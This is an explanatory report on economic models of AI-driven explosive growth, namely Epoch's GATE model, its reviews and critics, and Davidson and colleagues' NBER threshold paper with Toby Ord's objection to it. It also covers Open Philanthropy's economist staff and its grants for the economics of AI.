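The training requirement is extremely uncertain, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The elasticity is based on studies of how easily capital replaces labor, and there is no particular reason the same number should describe how easily one task replaces another. Epoch considers the three most important settings to be the training requirement, the point where automation starts, and the returns to research.

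### What happens in the default run

In the default run, the planner puts 24% of world output into AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion, according to Potlogea and Ho. The actual starting figure for AI computing power was $200 billion. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce at least that much value, so having it a few years sooner is worth a huge sum up front. World output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of them.

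Epoch also built three optional settings that make the results less extreme. One reduces the payoff from AI research, because companies capture only part of its benefits. Another makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The last keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three on, the economy still grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

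This is a weaker test than it seems, because of how Epoch models uncertainty. Investors in this run think there is a 50% chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks. Their doubt can delay investment, but in GATE the most optimistic possibility they consider always turns out to be true. Users can also cap automation below 100% of tasks, and Epoch reports similar results up to the cap as long as it is high enough.

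### What the reviewers asked for

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of a draft of *GATE*, one by Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, and the other by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. In its announcement, Epoch also thanked the economists Charles Jones, Tyler Cowen and Anton Korinek for feedback, but it credited only Golub and Greenblatt with extensive reviews.

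Golub thought GATE belonged on the reading list of any economist interested in the practical macroeconomics of AI, and that the paper could appear in a general economics journal or a leading macroeconomics journal. He particularly liked the distinction between better algorithms, which improve every chip, and better chips, which help only with new purchases. "To my knowledge, this has not been done before," he wrote. He also approved of the attention to physical limits and bottlenecks, which technology leaders often ignore.

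His one real disagreement was with the idea that an economy can accumulate labor by creating "digital workers". An AI worker is a program that someone switches on for a job and then off again, so in his view society accumulates algorithms and the specialized capital they run on, rather than labor. The dispute is mostly about wording, since the model's equations already track chips and algorithms.

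Golub's request about human-AI complementarity could change the results. GATE uses one fixed number for how well human and AI work complement each other. Golub pointed to work by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in which this relationship changes as AI improves. AI that does routine work makes an experienced professional more productive, but better AI may supervise or replace them. Golub didn't ask Epoch to build this into GATE, but he warned that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if it did.

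Epoch has not published a list of the changes it made in response. Some can be inferred by comparing Golub's requests with the finished paper:

| Golub's request | The March 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Explain the formulas, especially the cost of expanding capital quickly | Brief reasons: earlier studies for ordinary capital, factory building times for chips |
| Spell out the tradeoff between training and inference | An equation and a discussion, but nothing on why the largest models charge the most per word |
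| Study taxes and subsidies on investment | One optional setting, which lowers the payoff from AI research |
| Discuss how human-AI complementarity may change | Still fixed; listed as a limitation, citing Ide and Talamàs |
| Discuss new tasks that may appear for people | Left out; listed as a limitation |
| Clarify "labor accumulation" | Term kept; a footnote calls it a metaphor |
| Explain in the main text how Epoch solves the model | Still in an appendix |
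| Add a very simple version that shows one main insight | None |

After Golub read the draft, Epoch reworded the passage on training and inference that he had quoted. The citation and the footnote also match his comments closely, though they may have been there already. Epoch put most of the larger requests in the list of limitations, which was reasonable for a first version, and Golub himself expected follow-up papers to deal with them. But Epoch also published in a hurry. The appendix on solving the model still contains two notes between the authors about explanations they meant to add.

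Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the draft, thought it far too conservative. He expected AI systems to become much faster and better than human researchers, and possibly to find ways around the existing chip industry. As far as he could tell, GATE's assumptions effectively ignored superhuman AI, which he considered a fatal flaw. The fast scenario on Epoch's website, meant to be at the 95th percentile, was much slower than his median expectation. He struggled to see what GATE offered beyond Davidson's takeoff model. GATE's main attraction for economists was its realistic treatment of AI, but Greenblatt already knew that material and wanted forecasts.

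### Could the world economy grow 23% in 2027?

Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin of Boston University, two economists who had not reviewed the paper, discussed it on their podcast, Justified Posteriors, soon after it came out. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), they put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimate.

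Benzell's main point was that growth of that size has to come from nearly every part of the world economy, including people who mine by hand in Africa or clean houses in India. He argued that even if AI as capable as people arrived immediately and took over all the work that people can do remotely, perhaps a quarter of the total, there would be too little time before 2027 to automate physical work or reinvest the gains in more machines. He thought an intelligence explosion in the next few years was possible but doubted that it could show up in GDP so soon.

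Benzell said a fully automated economy would have to replace most of today's equipment, and Fradkin compared this to replacing the car fleet, which is still far from fully electric. GATE does not account for this because Epoch assumes that AI can do physical tasks with computing power alone, without robots.

They also objected to the single elasticity of substitution, which implies that every pair of tasks, including trimming hedges and driving buses, is equally hard to substitute. Benzell thought that most pairs of tasks probably substitute for each other quite well, but that a minority of closely linked tasks would hold the economy back. This is a more exact version of Benjamin Jones's argument against Davidson. We can learn little about those few tasks from an average elasticity, and nobody has measured them.

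Over lunch about a year earlier, Benzell had advised Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate, but Epoch let the model's planner choose it. Benzell still thought this was a mistake, because full automation would shift all income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do, and government deficits can also change national saving. Neither affects the planner's decisions, because it represents one average household. The default run depends heavily on investing a quarter of world output at once, so letting users set the saving rate may be the most practical of the reviewers' suggestions.

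Some of their other complaints were weaker. Benzell said he had no idea where the assumption of 10% initial automation came from, but the paper's appendix explains it. Fradkin was suspicious because changing the point where automation starts, a setting about which "no one has a clue", moved the growth surge from 2027 to 2028. That is a small shift, and the bigger worry is that the surge hardly moves. When Benzell chose the highest training requirement available, 10^41 calculations, the world economy still grew by 10% in 2030. He thought a model like this should at least allow for AI not taking off.

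The two economists found GATE too optimistic in some respects, but too pessimistic in that AI in the model never improves other technology. Fradkin valued it as a bridge between technologists and economists because it makes the technologists' assumptions clear enough to debate. Benzell agreed, but concluded that it was not yet a practical planning tool.

### The reply, and the forecasts so far

Potlogea and Ho defended GATE in June 2025 without mentioning the podcast. They defended two broad conclusions: bottlenecks restrain growth less than they had expected, and the world may be investing far too little in AI. They did not defend the 23% figure, which they called "extremely unlikely". Epoch's shorter documentation likewise describes the model's results as conditional on its assumptions, not as Epoch's own forecasts.

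For the first, they pointed out that the model still produced explosive growth after all their attempts to restrain it. They also noted that some critics faulted GATE for leaving out robots, market power and the slow spread of technology, while others faulted it for leaving out AI that rapidly improves itself. They took this as a reason for moderate confidence, and thought people who put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% were probably miscalibrated.

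The warning against near-certainty is sensible, but GATE does not provide much evidence for it. Objections from both sides may not cancel out. More importantly, many skeptics doubt that AI will take over most work soon. Potlogea and Ho cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. GATE cannot settle that disagreement, because Epoch assumes that enough computing power will automate everything. The model does show that if AI can do a large share of all tasks cheaply and soon, ordinary bottlenecks between tasks probably would not keep growth near 3%.

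Another difficulty is that growth in the more cautious run becomes explosive only around full automation, and Epoch warns in the longer documentation that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after that point. For example, the model's planner stops training AI once it can do every human task, although better systems might still do valuable things that people cannot. Epoch also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan, and advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a strange result persists.

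Potlogea and Ho's second conclusion rests on the $25 trillion figure, and they considered why real investors spend so much less. Companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, but lowering the payoff to reflect that barely changed the 2025 figure. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still an enormous share. They also mentioned future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits and the unknown cost of robots, but admitted that the main reason for the gap was "not entirely clear". They still saw the result as some evidence that the world invests too little. The result is at least as good evidence that something is wrong with the model. Unlike any real investor, the model's planner knows that full automation is coming and can redirect a quarter of the world economy in the first year.

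Evidence since then supports the same conclusion. American companies now invest roughly $400 billion a year in computing equipment, less than 2% of what GATE's planner spends on AI in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because GATE covers the whole world and includes research, but even three times the American figure would be under 5%. GATE's growth forecast for 2027 cannot be checked until that year is over, but as of December 2026 the US economy is still growing at a low single-digit rate, and world growth would have to rise from around 3% to 23% almost at once to match the forecast.

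GATE has done better on one qualitative prediction, that investment in chips and data centers surges well before AI produces much. In the model, this happens because the planner is preparing for later automation. Real AI investment has also risen quickly, and the extra output in Epoch's Nvidia study did not come from automation. Investors seem to be betting on future automation, though on a far smaller scale than in the model. Investment would look the same at this stage if their hopes were mistaken.

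## How Forethought worked with academic economists

GATE has so many components that it is hard to see which ones cause explosive growth. At Forethought, Tom Davidson worked on the same problem with a model small enough to solve on paper. His co-authors were three university economists, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, none of whom listed Forethought as an employer. Epoch eventually hired economists, but Forethought got most of its growth theory from co-authors like these.

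### Davidson and the staff at Forethought

Between Open Philanthropy and Forethought, Davidson was a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, where his first listed article dates from March 2025. He also sits on the board of Epoch, which coded his takeoff model and later built GATE.

Forethought had few economists of its own. Forethought's *Careers*, a recruitment page from late 2025, lists economics as one of six fields in which staff had backgrounds. Its only example of expertise Forethought wanted to add is technical thinking about how future AI models might be designed.

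Forethought's closest match to a staff economist is Hazel Browne, a research fellow who came from Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's page *Hazel Browne*, Browne studied mathematics at the University of Sydney and economics at the London School of Economics and MIT. The page lists no degrees, so Browne is a borderline case for counting as an economist. Isabel Juniewicz also worked at Forethought before going to Epoch.

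Outside economists also took part as guests. In spring 2026, Forethought interviewed Phil Trammell on its podcast about inequality after full automation. Trammell thinks Thomas Piketty's thesis about runaway inequality was probably wrong about the past but right about the future, because machines that can do all work would compete with workers instead of making them more productive.

Most of Davidson's writing at Forethought did not involve academic economists. Of the 20 articles on his staff page, one lists Houlden as a co-author and none lists Halperin or Korinek. The joint work with them was one line of research, but it produced the most formal model Forethought has been involved in.

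### From a research note to an NBER paper

The collaboration was already under way in March 2025. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) was a rough research note by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. They explained their reasoning in words and credited the mathematics behind it to forthcoming work by Halperin and Houlden.

The note is about what happens once AI does all the work of improving AI. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on r, the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. World population grew this way for most of history. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

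Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill applied this test to three feedback loops. They estimated a probability of about 50% that better AI software could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Their estimates were 65% for better chip designs, 80% for robots building more chips, and 90% for all three loops together. They left out regulation and anything else people might do to slow AI down.

A month later, the mathematics appeared in slides by all four co-authors. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that automating AI research would be enough to set off intense feedback loops. The slides already contain the condition for explosive growth used in later versions, with nearly the same numbers. Over the remaining year, the co-authors mostly made the model more general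 and addressed what the slides had left out.

| Version | Main content | Treatment of bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides, April 2025 | The condition for explosive growth, with rough parameter values | Listed among the things the model does not address |
| Draft, January 2026 | A general model with any number of research fields; the share of tasks AI would have to automate | Set aside |
| NBER working paper, April 2026 | A simulation that reaches a singularity within six years | Growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough |

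Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) thanked Trammell, Dan Carey and participants at the Oxford Global Priorities Workshop for comments on the January draft of *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Global priorities research is the study, by economists and philosophers, of which of the world's problems most deserve attention.) Carey is probably the Daniel Carey now at Epoch. The draft's readers therefore included academics as well as two people who would soon work for another forecasting group.

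In April the paper came out as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the best-known American outlet for economics papers not yet published in a journal. The bureau publishes only papers by its affiliates and their co-authors. Korinek was the only one of the four who listed an NBER affiliation in January, so Davidson could hardly have published there without him. The paper then went out on four mailing lists for economists, including those on growth and innovation, where growth economists were far more likely to see it than Davidson's earlier exchanges with skeptics.

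### What the model adds up

The model has four sectors. Three do research: software research improves AI algorithms, hardware research improves chips, and general research improves everything else. The fourth sector produces goods and services. AI does some fraction of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. The amount of AI labor depends on the quality of the software and the quality and number of chips.

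In this paper, "explosive" means superexponential: the growth rate itself keeps rising. It does not mean 30% growth a year. Growth becomes explosive in this sense when

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α) × βA) > 1

The four f's are the fractions of tasks that AI does in goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). The β's measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each kind of research. The share of output that goes to owners of capital is α, which leaves 1 − α for workers. (The January draft uses α for the workers' share instead.)

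A small increase in AI labor shows how the formula works. Suppose AI labor rises by 1% in every sector. In software research, AI does a fraction fS of the tasks, so total research effort rises by fS percent. Because ideas get harder to find, the extra effort eventually raises software quality by fS/βS percent. Better software lets the same chips do more work, so AI labor rises by another fS/βS percent.

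Hardware research adds fH/βH percent in the same way, since better designs let the same money buy more computing power. In goods production, more AI labor raises output, some of which pays for more chips, and this adds fY percent. General research also raises output and so pays for chips. Its effect is fA/βA divided by 1 − α, which is larger than fA/βA because the economy can also use the higher output to build factories and machines.

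If the four terms add up to more than 1, the original 1% leads to more than 1% in the next round, and each later round is bigger than the one before. Machines have this feedback loop, but human labor today does not, as Davidson had argued in 2021.

The draft includes the whole economy for a practical reason. The cost of building a leading AI model has grown about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a single model would cost more than 1% of US GDP in 2028. Developers could hardly keep raising their budgets at that pace unless AI also made the economy larger.

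The general version of the model allows research fields to help each other directly. One of the draft's examples is AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind AI system that designs chip layouts. Google reportedly used it for every generation of its AI chips from 2020 on, and those chips run better AI. In a version with only two fields, software and hardware, neither explodes by itself as long as its β is above zero, but together they do if the product of the two spillovers is greater than the product of the two β's. With βS at 1 and βH at 0.2, spillovers of 0.45 in each direction would be just enough.

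### Why the threshold is only 13%

For the economy as a whole, Davidson and colleagues use a β of 3.1, from Bloom's work. For hardware they use 0.2, the lowest value for any sector that Bloom studied, because chips have improved so much faster than research spending on them has grown. For software they use about 1. Workers receive about 60% of output. The condition then becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

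One automated task in hardware research therefore counts as much as five in software research or goods production, and nearly ten in general research. The thresholds below assume that AI automates the same fraction of tasks in every sector it enters.

| Sectors where AI does some of the work | Sum of the terms | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f | About 100% |
| Software research and goods production | 2f | 50% |
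| Hardware research | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| All four sectors | 7.54f | 13% |

Growth rises slowly at first and then very quickly as automation approaches the threshold for explosive growth. If each increase in AI labor leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or twice the original increase. If each leads to another nine tenths as large, the total is ten times the original. In the calibrated model, automating 8% of tasks everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive, so someone watching growth statistics might get little warning.

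The 13% threshold is surprisingly small, and hardware accounts for two-thirds of the total behind it. If chip research had the same β as software, the threshold would be 28%. There are good reasons to doubt that chips will keep improving as they have. Davidson and colleagues themselves point out that the smallest transistors are already about 2 nanometers, where physical limits may stop further shrinking.

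Forethought's March note also treats the hardware figure more cautiously. It starts from the same r of 5 (r equals 1/β as long as researchers do not get in each other's way). But human thinking makes up only around 60% of the inputs to chip research, and the rest is equipment and materials, so AI that replaces the thinking gets an r of about 3. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill then raise it to 6, because developers can use better chips to train more capable models as well as run more of them. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will run out. They also allow for a further cut, without giving a figure, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1. Using 4 in the formula would raise the threshold from 13% to 15%, and using 3 would raise it to 18%. These increases are modest, so the threshold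 would stay low unless chip research became several times harder.

Adding a fixed resource such as land, with 10% of output, matters even less. It moves the threshold from 13% to 14%.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also published a shorter account for a general audience of economists, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In it they claim that automating a hardware research task has ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production. Their own formula gives a ratio of five for that comparison, while ten is roughly the ratio when hardware research is compared with general research.

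They also write in the column that the labor share, the returns to research and the share of automated tasks are "all observable". The labor share is more or less observable. Most of the arguments below are about the returns to research, and the share of automated tasks depends on how one counts tasks, including those that AI only half completes. A threshold of 13% is hard to use as a warning sign if economists cannot agree whether AI now does 5% of the work or 15%.

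### How quickly do software ideas get harder to find?

The value of β for software barely affects the 13% figure, but Aschenbrenner's claim that automating AI research alone is enough depends on it. At a β of 1, AI would have to do essentially all software research to reach the threshold.

The evidence comes mostly from older kinds of software. Epoch researchers had estimated r by comparing how much faster programs became with how much research went into them:

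| Area of software | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |

An r of 0.8 would rule out an explosion from software alone, while 1.4 would produce one once AI did about 70% of the research. None of these areas is the development of large AI models. Davidson and colleagues explain that r is hard to estimate there, partly because the amount of research input is hard to estimate. The method also assumes that research and progress have settled into steady growth, and AI research has been growing far too quickly for that. Davidson and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate of 1.2 to 1.8, but chose the older range of about 0.8 to 1.3 because it is more conservative.

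Forethought's other estimates have even wider ranges. Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence in March 2025 and thought a reasonable range for r was 0.5 to 2, allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments. Davidson and Houlden later used a central value of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The central value is higher than the chess and linear programming figures partly because those figures miss the new abilities that AI research produces in addition to making existing ones cheaper.

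All these numbers come from human research, and AI researchers may be different. Davidson and colleagues mention that AI researchers could do better because copies of a model are all equally good, whereas the average scientist probably gets a little worse when a country hires more of them. The parallelization limits that Trammell described a few months after commenting on the draft could make AI researchers do worse. The simple condition leaves out the standard penalty for crowding, though a more general version in the paper includes it. Neither version has a separate technology for coordinating researchers.

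There is also some double counting, because Bloom's figure for the whole economy already includes progress in chips and software. Davidson and colleagues assume the overlap is small. Even if it isn't, correcting for it would hardly change the total, because the general research term adds so little.

### A singularity within six years

The January draft of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) had no dates. The April version added a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In that simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

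A singularity here means that a quantity in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. If each takes only 1% less time, they take a hundred years. So an economy barely past the threshold may take many decades to get anywhere near a singularity, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their column.

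With the January parameter values, full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33. The total of 1.33 is well above the threshold. But if r for software were 0.5, the lower end of Eth and Davidson's range, the total would be 0.83 and growth would not explode. The small amount of automation in the rest of the economy is therefore important, and most of its contribution comes from chip research.

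The starting pace is also fast. According to the column, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. A similar loop starting from the 2 or 3% annual growth of an ordinary economy would take far longer.

In the column, Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks. The figure appears without that warning in the abstract of the NBER paper, right before the sentence about bottlenecks, so readers could easily take it for a forecast.

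Davidson had already worked on the timing question with Houlden. Forethought published their report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in August 2025, between the slides and the draft. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI can do all AI research and that only software improves. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen within one year.

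They used the same family of growth equations but included two factors that the condition for explosive growth leaves out: the immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and the distance to fundamental limits on how efficient software can become. The third factor in their model is r.

The 60% estimate is higher than the roughly 50% that Forethought had given for software progress accelerating by itself, but the two are compatible because a large acceleration doesn't require explosive growth. If automation immediately made research five times as fast, three years of progress could fit into one year even if progress slowed down from then on. Explosive growth can also begin very slowly. The August report's estimate is more useful for someone preparing for the next few years, although it depends on the uncertain values that Davidson and Houlden chose for all three factors.

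The August report also covers AI progress but makes no prediction about the economy. In the NBER paper's model, better AI raises GDP, and higher GDP pays for more AI. Economists are more likely to care about GDP than about AI progress, but they are also more likely to object to how the model predicts it.

### Bottlenecks between tasks

The most important simplification in the January draft concerns how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The total amount of labor in a sector is then

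human labor^(1 − f) × AI labor^f

With 13% of tasks automated, a thousand times as much AI labor multiplies the total by about 2.5, and a million times as much multiplies it by 6. The total has no upper limit, because more work on a few tasks can always make up for too little work on the others.

The result is very different if the elasticity is below 1. In the extreme case, to use the draft's example, making unlimited left shoes doesn't help if there are no more right shoes. At an elasticity of 0.6, the default in GATE, unlimited AI labor on 13% of tasks would raise the total by only 23%, or by 42% if the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Growth would speed up for a while and then return to normal. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe this effect in a 2026 paper. As AI workers become abundant, adding more of them raises output by less and less.

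Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but they reply in the April paper that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The arithmetic supports them. At the same elasticity of 0.6, and with displaced workers free to move, unlimited AI labor on half of all tasks would multiply total labor by almost six, and on 90% of tasks by more than 300. Continued automation would therefore keep raising the limit that bottlenecks impose.

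But the reply changes the conclusion. With bottlenecks, automating 13% of tasks and stopping there no longer produces explosive growth. Explosive growth then depends on how fast automation moves through the remaining 87%, and the January draft does not try to model that pace. Davidson and Benjamin Jones had disagreed about this in 2021, and the new model makes their disagreement more precise but does not settle it. Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility", which seems right.

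In the slides, Davidson and colleagues also consider why automating agriculture wasn't enough for a growth explosion, given that tractors produced more food, which fed more people, who could build better tractors. They suggest that perhaps it was enough, since growth sped up over the long run. Otherwise, ideas may get harder to find at a faster rate outside software and chips, or bottlenecks may have limited growth. If bottlenecks were the main reason, AI could run into them too, and a low β for chips would not help much.

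In September 2026, Davidson argued in an article for Forethought that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

### Toby Ord's objection

Forethought has no house views and encourages people to publish work that others on the team disagree with. In August 2026 it published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which directly challenges the kind of model that Davidson had helped build. The paper is by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who regularly collaborates with Forethought.

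Ord argues that models borrowed from economics make a singularity look easier to reach than it is. In these models, the speed of AI progress depends only on how good AI already is. As AI improves, it needs less time to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. A singularity requires infinitely many generations before a fixed date, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero.

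Suppose each generation takes at least a month. There can then be at most 24 generations in two years, and 24 finite improvements give a finite result, however large each one is. Progress could still be extremely fast, but there would be no singularity.

Ord also shows that growth can be superexponential without ever reaching a singularity. In the usual equations, the growth rate rises in proportion to some power of AI's ability, and any power above zero leads to a singularity. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of ability, growth still overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at all times. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. The NBER paper calls both kinds of growth "explosive", which hides the difference.

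Ord grants that probably nobody in the field expects anything to become infinite. Davidson and colleagues had written in January that their condition was best read as a threshold for a temporary takeoff, which real limits would eventually end. Ord's objection therefore does little to weaken the condition as a description of how a takeoff might begin. It weakens the six-year figure more, because that figure is the date of a singularity. Ord expects the superexponential phase to end around when developers can no longer shorten the generation time, which could happen well before software or chips reach their limits.

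Ord also has a criticism in the opposite direction, which is that the models may understate what is possible. They measure how efficiently AI can do the research that people do now, so they describe an explosion in the amount of labor but not AI becoming more intelligent than people. Ord thinks AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency, and would presumably choose the better mix. Greenblatt had made a similar complaint about GATE.

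## Open Philanthropy's grants, the Stanford course and the workshops

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had less need than Forethought to recruit economists from universities because it already employed several. But they mostly worked on global health, innovation policy and economic growth in general, and the growth models behind its AI forecasts came from Davidson, who is not an economist. Open Philanthropy contributed more to the economics of AI through its grants than through its own economists. It was Epoch's main donor, and it also funded a workshop and a summer course for economics students at Stanford.

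### The economists on its staff

Matt Clancy comes closest to working on AI and growth. According to Coefficient Giving's page *Matt Clancy*, he has a doctorate in economics from Iowa State University and has worked at Iowa State, the US Department of Agriculture and the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022 to lead its program on innovation policy and took over the new Abundance and Growth Fund in March 2025, but neither job was about forecasting AI. He also writes *New Things Under the Sun*, a review of innovation research that he keeps up to date.

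In 2023 Clancy and Besiroglu published a debate on whether AI would make economic growth explosive or would be one more useful invention that leaves GDP growth about where it is. Clancy was the skeptic. The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the debate but, according to a wiki page titled *Matt Clancy*, thought it should have said more about the long-run acceleration of growth, which Davidson had also stressed in 2021. In Alexander's view, growth departed from that accelerating trend only around 1960, and AI might simply restore it.

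At least five other staff members have doctorates in economics. Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing side of the organization, earned his at MIT in 2018 with research on politics and development, according to MIT Economics' *Alumni spotlight* (2026). Three more arrived in 2024:

- David Bernard, from the Paris School of Economics, joined in January to look for new causes to fund, according to Open Philanthropy.
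- Peter Hickman, from Harvard, joined in July. He works on how to estimate the cost-effectiveness of global health grants (Coefficient Giving's *Peter Hickman* describes the post).
- Oliver Kim, from Berkeley, joined in August to work on global growth, as Coefficient Giving's *Oliver Kim* explains.

So the organization was hiring economists at about the time Epoch was advertising for one, but for other subjects.

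The fifth, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, did move to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Rossa O’Keeffe-O’Donovan* lists a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania and posts at Oxford in the economics department and the Global Priorities Institute. He spent his first years comparing causes in global health and now directs grants for technical AI safety, a job that has little to do with economics. Caleb Watney, who has a master's degree in economics, arrived in July 2026 to oversee US AI policy, the Abundance and Growth Fund and government relations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

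David Roodman is a borderline case. His degree is in mathematics, but he spent eleven years at the Center for Global Development and has studied the path of the human economy over thousands of years, a history Davidson also relied on. According to Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman*, he now looks for flaws in the research behind possible global health grants.

### Did the modeling move to grantees?

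Open Philanthropy seems to have done much less economic modeling of AI itself after 2023, while Epoch did much more. In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced in its newsletter that it had finished several reports for its "worldview investigations", which is research on large questions that affect how it divides money among causes. Davidson's growth report came out that year. Open Philanthropy still listed Davidson as a senior research analyst in early 2024, but by March 2025 he was publishing at Forethought. Browne also left for Forethought, and Juniewicz later joined Epoch.

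The rest of the worldview team soon left too. The former leader of the organization's research on prioritizing among global catastrophic risks, including AI, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team had wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members had taken other jobs. The organization had little capacity left for pure research on those risks, although its grantmakers still did a good deal of research as part of their work.

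This looks more like the result of staff departures than a plan to outsource. Open Philanthropy had also been funding the same kind of research internally and externally for some time. In February 2023, at least a year before Davidson left, it gave Epoch $188,558 for what it likewise called "worldview investigations". Epoch then coded his takeoff model. The external researchers continued with a larger budget after the internal ones left.

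The same reply helps explain why the economists worked on other things. Its author had led a separate team on prioritizing among catastrophic risks, which managers closed because they doubted it would answer its most important questions. Grantmakers in areas such as AI knew their subjects better than a general research team could. A separate team had been more useful in global health because it could explore new literatures and build quantitative models, as economists are trained to do. Economists also had much less literature to explore on the economics of very advanced AI.

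The organization began winding down its Forecasting Fund in February 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools that make predictions or help people reason. A year earlier, it had awarded the Forecasting Research Institute a three-year forecasting grant of $10,080,000 (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*), and the institute may need other funding when that runs out. The closure matters less for Epoch, whose general support came from the AI program and which received its largest grant, $22.7 million, eight months after the announcement.

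### What the grants were for

The two Stanford grants were specifically for the economics and social effects of transformative AI. Some grants to Epoch mention economics as one part of its work.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | $1,960,000 | June 2022 | General support; economics not mentioned |
| Epoch | $188,558 | February 2023 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
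| Epoch | $6,922,565 | April 2023 | General support, including forecasts of AI's economic impacts |
| Epoch | $4,132,488 | April 2024 or February 2025 | The same, over two years |
| Stanford | $120,000 | Uncertain | Workshop on economic and societal impacts |
| Stanford | $165,000 | March 2025 | Trammell's summer course |

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch's subject as trends in machine learning and the arrival of transformative AI. From April 2023, Open Philanthropy also included advanced AI's "subsequent economic impacts". The same phrase appears in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, a record from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. That record dates the $4.1 million grant to February 2025, while Epoch AI's *Funders* dates it to April 2024. The earlier date fits better with the large grants before and after it, which were made in April 2023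 and April 2025.

The two grants that mention economic impacts total about $11.1 million, but not all of that should be counted as money for economics, because Epoch could spend general support as it liked and put much of its effort into technical data. The new wording also matches the aims Epoch had stated in its report on 2022, so the funder was probably describing what Epoch already wanted to do. The two Stanford grants total $285,000, equal to 0.6% of everything the funder has given Epoch.

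It is unclear when the $120,000 workshop took place. Open Philanthropy names the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Erik Brynjolfsson leads, as one of the organizers. The workshop may have been the one on the economics of transformative AI at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) thanked the Asilomar participants for helping with a draft research agenda, which the three economists later turned into an NBER working paper. They thanked the lab, not Open Philanthropy, for funding, so the connection is only a guess.

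They drew on Open Philanthropy's ideas in any case, taking their definition of transformative AI from Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, and citing Davidson's growth report for the threshold of 30% growth a year.

Open Philanthropy's grant program for new university courses invited proposals for courses on how human-level AI would affect economic growth, and offered established academics roughly $30,000 to $50,000. Open Philanthropy listed Korinek's "Growth and Labor in the Age of AI" among courses that it had not funded but would have been excited to fund. Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records that Korinek received $109,564 from another funder for research on the economics of transformative AI.

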